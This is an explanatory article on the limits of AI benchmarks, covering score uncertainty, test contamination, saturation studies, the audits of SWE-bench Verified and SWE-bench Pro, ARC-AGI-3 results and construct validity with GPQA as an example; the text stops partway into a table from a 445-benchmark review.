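# Why AI systems are hard to evaluate: benchmarks, incentives and third-party audits

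## What a benchmark is and what its score can support

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and other people increasingly use them to make decisions about those models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and many people who read the scores never run a test themselves. A hospital deciding whether to let a model answer patients' questions, or a regulator deciding whether a product can go on the market, needs to know whether the model is safe for its purpose. A published score is evidence of that safety only under conditions that readers seldom get to check.

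*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks. Providers of high-risk systems will use them to show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and officials will use them to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks and urge policymakers to apply benchmarks with caution.

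A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, which is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system. Experts who try to provoke a model into harmful answers are evaluating it, and so is a hospital that watches its nurses use the model for a month. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of AI measurement bodies, describes evaluation as a broad field that includes automated tests, in which software grades the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot meet every objective, though they may suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

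In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines whether claims are true and standards are met. An auditor may run benchmarks, but may also read internal records and interview staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts audit the companies that build the most capable models, checking the companies' safety and security claims against non-public information. They argue that even rigorous tests of a model alone cannot settle every safety claim, because risk also comes from the hardware that runs the model and from how the company governs itself.

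### The held-out test

An algorithm trains a model by adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit a collection of examples, called training data. A model can fit those examples by memorising them, so good results on training data are weak evidence of how it will perform on new cases. The developer therefore trains the model on only part of the data, and the model is then scored on the rest, called test data.

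In symbols, take a model *f* and *n* test cases, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The test yields the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the scoring rule, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the cases that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions for using the average error as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may have trained the model on it. The test cases must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them.

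When these conditions hold, the held-out test guarantees an estimate of performance on new cases, but only those from the same source. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 500 questions from a medical licensing exam. A hospital can then expect it to get roughly 90% of further questions from that exam right. But questions from the hospital's patients come from a different source. Patients leave out symptoms, misspell drug names and ask things no examiner would think of, so the score doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on their questions.

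It has also become hard to check whether a test is independent of the model. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually cannot find out whether that text was contaminated, meaning that it included the test questions or close variants of them. One response is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that the agency keeps in a closed environment. Secrecy can keep the questions out of training data, but they may still be unlike the cases a model would handle in practice, such as a hospital's patients.

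### How precise a score is

A test with a finite number of questions leaves some room for luck. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the questions count as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole population, is

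√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here about 2.6 points, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a rival model scores 92% on the same test. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 2-point lead then has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be noise. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, which is still wider than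 the lead. Miller observes that developers usually print the highest number in bold, often without any such check.

The simple formula also understates the standard error when a test's questions come in related groups. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each given in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error nearly doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

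People use the word "accuracy" for two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the exact questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which comes only from whether the model would answer the same questions the same way again. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers nearly always want to know about generalized accuracy.

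This arithmetic does not account for how severe the errors are. A model that gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance of answering 500 independent questions without giving one. For a hospital, the chance that a test misses such answers could matter more than the error bar on the average score.

### Comparing methods and making decisions

Computer buyers used benchmarks before machine learning researchers did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to reports that the Auerbach Corporation developed in 1962, which let customers compare computers on set tasks before buying. By 1976 the US government was using standard test programs when it bought computer systems. AI research adopted benchmarks in the 1980s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, needed to find out whether the projects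 it funded were making progress. Its Common Task Framework had a public training set, a group of competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scored their entries.

ImageNet is the best-known success of this approach. It is a large collection of photographs in labelled categories, many of them dog breeds, and the task is to assign each photograph to the right category. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other algorithms by a wide margin. Its win started what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution", after some 25 years of dwindling interest and funding. Every competitor had faced the same task and scoring rule, so an easier test could not explain the result, and the benchmark correctly showed researchers which method to pursue.

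Raji and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they define a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, keep the first half of that definition but replace the second with users who use the benchmark to inform their decisions. Their paper introduces BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks by the ways they can mislead such users. Its first author, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

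A benchmark can be useful to researchers, who mostly need to know how models rank, but inadequate for a hospital, which needs to know how accurate a model will be. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. A laboratory choosing a method in 2013 could therefore trust the ImageNet ranking, but a hospital would have been wrong to expect the same accuracy on its own scans.

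Even the ranking is less reliable for language models. They may have been trained on very different amounts of material that resembles the test, and developers often combine many tasks into one score. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

Decisions also depend on the consequences of errors, which an average leaves out. Two weather models with the same average error are not equally useful if only one of them misses storms. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. A lower average error is a reasonable sign of progress for someone developing forecasting methods, but a policymaker choosing a model to put into service can rely on the score only if it reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

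Researchers want to download a benchmark's questions so that they can repeat each other's results and see where a model goes wrong. But public questions can end up in training data, and later scores then overstate what models can do. McGregor and colleagues argue that this problem, which affects how long a test stays useful, is the only real conflict between researchers and decision-makers, who otherwise want the same things. The ImageNet evidence suggests that the two groups' needs differ more than this. A test that overstates every model by ten points still ranks the models correctly, so a researcher can use it, but a hospital needs to know how well a model actually performs.

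Many benchmark authors never meant their tests to support decisions of this kind. Companies report the scores for commercial products all the same.

### Goodhart's law

Commercial use raises the stakes of a score, which makes it more vulnerable to a problem that the British economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The usual wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote in 1976 that school achievement tests can be a fair indicator of learning when teachers aim at general competence, but lose that value once the scores become the goal of teaching.

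Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and benchmarks have sometimes remained useful despite it. ImageNet supported real improvements through nearly a decade of fierce competition, even though researchers put the test data on the internet when, according to statistical theory, they should have locked it away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, in his view, they worked when they should not have.

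With AI benchmarks, the law takes two forms that need different remedies. In one, developers optimise for the benchmark by training a model on material that resembles the test, or by adjusting the model until its score goes up. The score then rises more than the ability it is supposed to represent. Fresh or secret questions help here, because a developer cannot easily prepare a model for questions that nobody outside the testing body has seen.

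In the other form, developers choose which measure to show. They can do this without tampering with any test or publishing an incorrect number. Suppose a developer gives a model ten different tests of 500 questions each, and its true accuracy on all ten is 90%. By luck alone, the best of the ten results will average about 92%. If the model is really stronger in some areas than in others, the developer can gain far more by choosing which result to show. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this. A reader would need to know which tests the developer ran and all the results, and public material rarely includes that information. Brundage and colleagues point out that it seldom reveals even whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

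## How tests stop telling models apart

A benchmark that separates models well when it comes out may no longer do so a few years later. When a large collection of competition mathematics problems appeared in March 2021, the best score its makers reported was 6.9%, by GPT-2. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of those problems. All five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so a buyer choosing among them learns almost nothing from the scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, near the maximum, that it cannot separate them.

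Scores can bunch together like this because the models have trained on the questions, because developers have tuned their models against the same test for years, or because the models have mastered the task. The leaderboard looks much the same in each case, but the buyer should draw different conclusions. If all five models have mastered this kind of mathematics, the buyer can take the cheapest. If they have memorised the answers, the scores are hardly evidence that they can do mathematics.

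### Contamination

Contamination is usually accidental. People copy a benchmark's questions and answers into forums, papers and code repositories, and developers collect training text from all three. Developers can filter out known test questions, but a paraphrase or translation may get through, and so may the textbook or bug report a question came from.

Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Schaeffer that a model trained directly on a test gets nearly every answer right. Ordinary contamination is more diluted, but it seems to be common. They also cite Balloccu and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That same year, Deng and colleagues removed parts of real test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill the gaps with suspiciously high accuracy.

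Recall of this kind is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much training on the question raised the score, since the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that cannot recite a question may still have benefited from training on it. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see how far the scores fall.

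Contamination can also distort rankings, because some models have seen more test-like material than others. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt proposes that testers train every model on the same task-specific material before scoring it. But a buyer or regulator with ordinary access to a commercial system often cannot train it.

### Tuning against the same test

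A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its questions. Suppose engineers score a model, change something, score it again and keep the change only if the score went up. After a thousand rounds, they will have kept some changes that help in general and some that just happen to suit the test's questions. A held-out test requires a model that is independent of the test data, but earlier scores have shaped this one.

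How much damage this can do depends on whether the developer looks at the scores along the way. Take *k* models and a test of *n* questions, and suppose first that the developer fixes all *k* models before scoring any of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a given model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the *k* models is at most *k* times as large. Setting that to 5% and solving for ε gives

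ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models. The error grows very slowly with the number of models, roughly as √(log k / n) for k models and n questions, so one test can accurately score a great many models if nobody adapts them to the scores.

If each new model may depend on all the earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions. For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, that is 0.32, about twelve times the 0.026 given by √(log k / n).

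To see where the extra error comes from, imagine a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone who submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet will score close to 50%, typically about 0.4 points above or below. The guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 are now slightly better than chance on this test, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, but the guesser would still get 50% on any new questions. This works without reading the test because the scores alone provide enough information about the answers.

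Real developers try ideas they have some reason to believe in, and good ideas tend to help on new questions too. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to what happens in practice, so researchers have had to measure the damage.

The best-known measurement is from 2019, when Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* By then, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. The four collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and they concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. If years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the fall, the later models, which came after many more rounds of competition, should have lost the most. Instead, the models largely kept their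 order, and the better ones usually led by an even larger margin on the new photographs.

Hardt relies on results like this one to defend benchmarks as a source of rankings rather than accuracy figures. He points out that more than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and that its ranking of popular models still largely agrees with ImageNet's. Quanta Magazine, which interviewed him in October 2026, reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

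The defence is convincing for ImageNet, where the leading models were often several points apart. It helps little once a test has saturated, because the order of the top models is then mostly luck. If five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2% on 500 questions, their ranking might well change on another 500.

### When models outgrow a test

A test can also stop distinguishing between models because they have become too good at it. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. To place a model on this scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated its limit at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, but with a confidence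 interval from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model was clearly better than earlier ones, but it was unclear whether progress had sped up.

This is the least worrying reason for a test to stop telling models apart. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was valid and the models really can do the task. Testers can again check this with fresh questions, since a model that has mastered the task should do about as well on them. But the ImageNet result shows that scores can fall by more than ten points merely because the new questions are a little harder, so testers have to match the difficulty of old and new questions before they blame memorisation for the difference.

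### How common saturation is

Until recently, researchers mostly judged by eye whether a benchmark was saturated. Akhtar and colleagues set out to measure it. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, added some from highly cited papers, and filtered the list down to 60 text-based benchmarks with usable leaderboards. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They first estimate the standard error of the difference,

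SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α],

where *n* is the number of questions. They then divide the gap between the two scores by this error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,  S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is tiny compared with the error, R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. In the study, an S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

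The formula has an unusual exponent, α. With α = 1 it gives the ordinary standard error for two independent scores, but the study uses α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the top model scores 92% and the fifth 89% on a test of 500 questions. At α = 0.5 the formula treats the test as if it had about 22 questions, so the standard error is 8.8 points, R is 0.34 and S is about 0.89, just short of very high saturation. At α = 1 the standard error is 1.9 points, R is 1.62 and S is about 0.07, which counts as low. The same two scores can therefore put the benchmark near the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on the researchers' choice of α.

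They chose 0.5 because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with α = 1 the largest ones would almost never count as saturated. Leaderboard scores are also noisier than the ordinary formula implies, since testers use different setups and some questions have wrong reference answers. But the study doesn't estimate how much noisier, and the choice of α has a large effect on the index. The table lists five benchmarks that the study describes in detail, with the index recalculated at α = 1 from the study's figures.

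| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated in the study, yet its first and fifth models are almost three ordinary standard errors apart, enough to distinguish them by the usual statistical standard. The categories don't fit well at α = 1 either, because MATH-500 would then count as having low saturation even though its one-point gap is well within the noise.

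Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to α. The benchmarks rank very similarly at α = 0.5 and α = 1, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category, out of five. So the study is fairly good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence for its headline claim that nearly half of them are saturated.

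The index also ignores how close the top models are to the ceiling, although the study's own definition requires them to be close both to it and to each other. On LiveBench, the top models scored only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that the models are far from solving.

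In a regression that combined many properties of the benchmarks, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects on saturation. Older tests were more saturated and larger ones less so. Part of the effect of size follows from the formula for the saturation index, because for any given gap between models, more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. Adding questions still helps, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

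The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is suggestive but not strong. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this simple trend was not statistically significant. After the researchers accounted for age, how often other papers cited a benchmark or developers reported it made no clear difference. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

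### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

To find out why a particular test has stopped working, someone has to examine its questions, not just the leaderboard scores. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of programming ability.

Each problem in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Software then checks that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. Many of the original problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

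Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

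The most common flaw was a check that required details the model could not have known. In one problem from the pylint project, the checks look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails if it names the function something else. Other checks tested for features that the description left out. In a problem from the mathematics package SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but a model has to fix all three to pass.

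The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 kept failing, where faulty checks are likely to be more common, so it is a poor guide to the other 362. But it amounts to some 82 problems, about 16% of the whole test. If a model could not solve any of them without inside knowledge, its score without that knowledge could not go much above 84%. The leading models were already scoring close to that, and the small gaps between them were little evidence of which one wrote better code.

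Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth about 6 points on the test, as much as the field had gained in six months.

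To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the test. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and a separate model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

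OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had developed with longer and more realistic tasks. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249.

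These figures imply that models passed some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so it failed only about 20% of the tasks, but even by the lower count 27% were broken. Some had checks so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, but by the agents' count this was the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks. The best model must therefore have also passed tasks whose descriptions were misleading or left out something the checks required. It could have done so through lucky guesses, good knowledge of a project's habits, or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

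OpenAI attributes the flaws in both tests to their reuse of bug reports and checks that programmers had written for each other. Programmers usually had a long discussion between the report and the checks, and never meant either to be a self-contained exam question. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That costs more, but it would keep the questions off the internet until someone used them.

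### Hidden, refreshed and supervised tests

Secret questions prevent contamination only while they stay secret, which is hard to ensure because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the developer's computers. Secrecy also doesn't prevent tuning. As the random guesser shows, a developer that can submit as often as it likes can learn about a hidden test from the scores alone. Whoever runs such a test therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as guard the questions.

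Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and warned test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether private benchmarks take longer to saturate. Even if all four had been unsaturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard of significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated.

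Other test makers replace the questions regularly. A question written after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, but Akhtar and colleagues cite them as evidence that refreshed tests can saturate too. LiveBench is the better example, because its top five models are within about a point of each other and the result doesn't depend much on α. Refreshing also makes it harder to compare scores over time. New questions may be slightly harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet photographs were, so testers have to rerun the old models on each new set.

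Supervised tests go further by having someone other than the developer run them. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing unfavourably with university entrance exams and proposes a system called PeerBench. Models would run in a sealed environment, on questions from a bank that contributors keep renewing. The questions would be published only later, so that researchers could check them without spoiling them for current models. PeerBench is meant to work alongside open benchmarks, and its designers say that its reliability and governance still need research. McGregor and colleagues' BenchRisk instead scores existing benchmarks on longevity, meaning how well they are protected against losing their value over time.

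The ARC-AGI series shows how long a carefully protected test can last. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the series, two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%. The foundation reports top scores only on fully or partly private task sets, to limit contamination and overfitting. Even so, Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on each of the first two versions.

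The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts the model into small games without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. The ratio is squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1%.

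Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal scaffold and carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

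OpenAI itself first published results of this kind in July, after its model had scored far below Anthropic's. François Chollet, who created the series, accepted the method. He rules out scaffolds built to beat the benchmark, but considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and testers report them clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) includes the November scores.

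Whether ARC-AGI-3 still separates models therefore depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores range from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup and from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard one. A developer comparing its next two models could still learn something from the standard setup but very little from the adapted one.

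Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for this rise. The scores come from games that the foundation does not publish, and preparing for specific games does not seem to carry over to others. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The models did get better at learning unfamiliar games. Keeping the games secret could not slow that improvement, but it made the final score believable, unlike scores on SWE-bench Verified.

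ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this in September. Each game is small, with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike nearly all the work people want AI models to do.

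## Why test scores fail to predict behaviour in use

A test can mislead people even if no model was trained on its questions and no model is close to a perfect score. Before a buyer can use a score to make a decision, someone has to define the property the developer advertises, choose tasks that represent it, decide which answers count as right, and draw a conclusion about how the model will behave in use. A mistake at any of these steps can make an accurate score useless for the decision.

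Psychologists have the same difficulty, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) adapts a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word like "reasoning". Researchers narrow this down to an explicit definition, build an instrument such as a benchmark, and use it to take measurements. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, with little or no definition in between.

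### What GPQA can show

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a carefully made benchmark that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34% right, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on average. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they judged flawed in retrospect.

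GPQA no longer separates the best models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, while Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Models don't seem to depend on the exact wording of the questions. In *VeRA* (2026), 16 models averaged 79.3% on the Diamond questions and 79.4% on 871 variants of them. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the variants are still multiple-choice questions and language models validated the answers. But even if no model had ever seen GPQA and the best score were still 39%, it would be a mistake to read the score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

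Many developers treat a benchmark score as a measure of a broad ability. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. The heading doesn't define "reasoning", which could mean working out the consequences of unfamiliar assumptions, finding the error in a proof, or designing an experiment, and a model might be good at one and bad at another. Reuel notes that GPQA was built for a different purpose, to study how people can supervise AI systems on questions they cannot answer themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight.

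That purpose influenced the choice of questions. Diamond keeps only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This tends to exclude questions that a clever outsider could reason out in half an hour, so it favours specialised knowledge, perhaps more than reasoning. The filter also complicates comparisons with people. Artificial Analysis includes the experts' 65% accuracy in its description of Diamond, but that figure comes from the full set. Diamond leaves out the questions that the expert checkers got wrong, so their accuracy on it must be higher.

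The scoring rule creates another gap, because a model only has to pick one of four answers. A model that knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 39%, the same as GPT-4. Models can also work backwards from the options or rule some of them out. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options help. They had people pick out 126 Diamond questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. Models then answered in their own words, and another language model checked whether each answer matched the official one. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model in the study got only 60%.

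The ranking of the models changed too. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, defends benchmarks mainly as a source of rankings. The version without options is closer to ordinary use, because a scientist who asks a chatbot a question doesn't supply four answers to choose from.

A worse problem is that some multiple-choice tests can be partly solved from the answer options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing would give 10%. GPQA, another multiple-choice test, was built with explicit measures against such shortcuts.

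The last step is the conclusion that someone draws from the score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that a test is not valid or invalid in itself, only for a particular claim. They consider three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
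- It can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields.
- It has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond existing human specialisms.

GPQA scores are direct evidence for the first claim, as long as the questions cover the three subjects well. To support the second, researchers would need to test other sciences and other kinds of question. The third is about general reasoning, an abstract ability that no single test can measure directly. Researchers would have to define it, then show that GPQA scores rise and fall with other measures of it but not with measures of something else, such as memory.

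Researchers can sometimes check whether a benchmark score predicts a specific result, instead of whether it measures an abstract ability. If models with higher GPQA scores also do better on doctoral qualifying exams, a buyer can use GPQA to predict exam results without defining reasoning. But this requires models with a range of scores. Once they all score about 95%, their scores differ too little to predict exam results.

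Reuel asks whether a high score on GPQA means that Claude can write a research paper or help with high school homework. GPQA's multiple-choice questions, each with four options, don't test either. Writing a paper involves choosing a question, judging conflicting evidence and noticing when an analysis has gone wrong.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how common such weaknesses are. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, such as those about speed rather than ability, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected 445 of these. For each one, a reviewer answered a set of questions about what the benchmark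 was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
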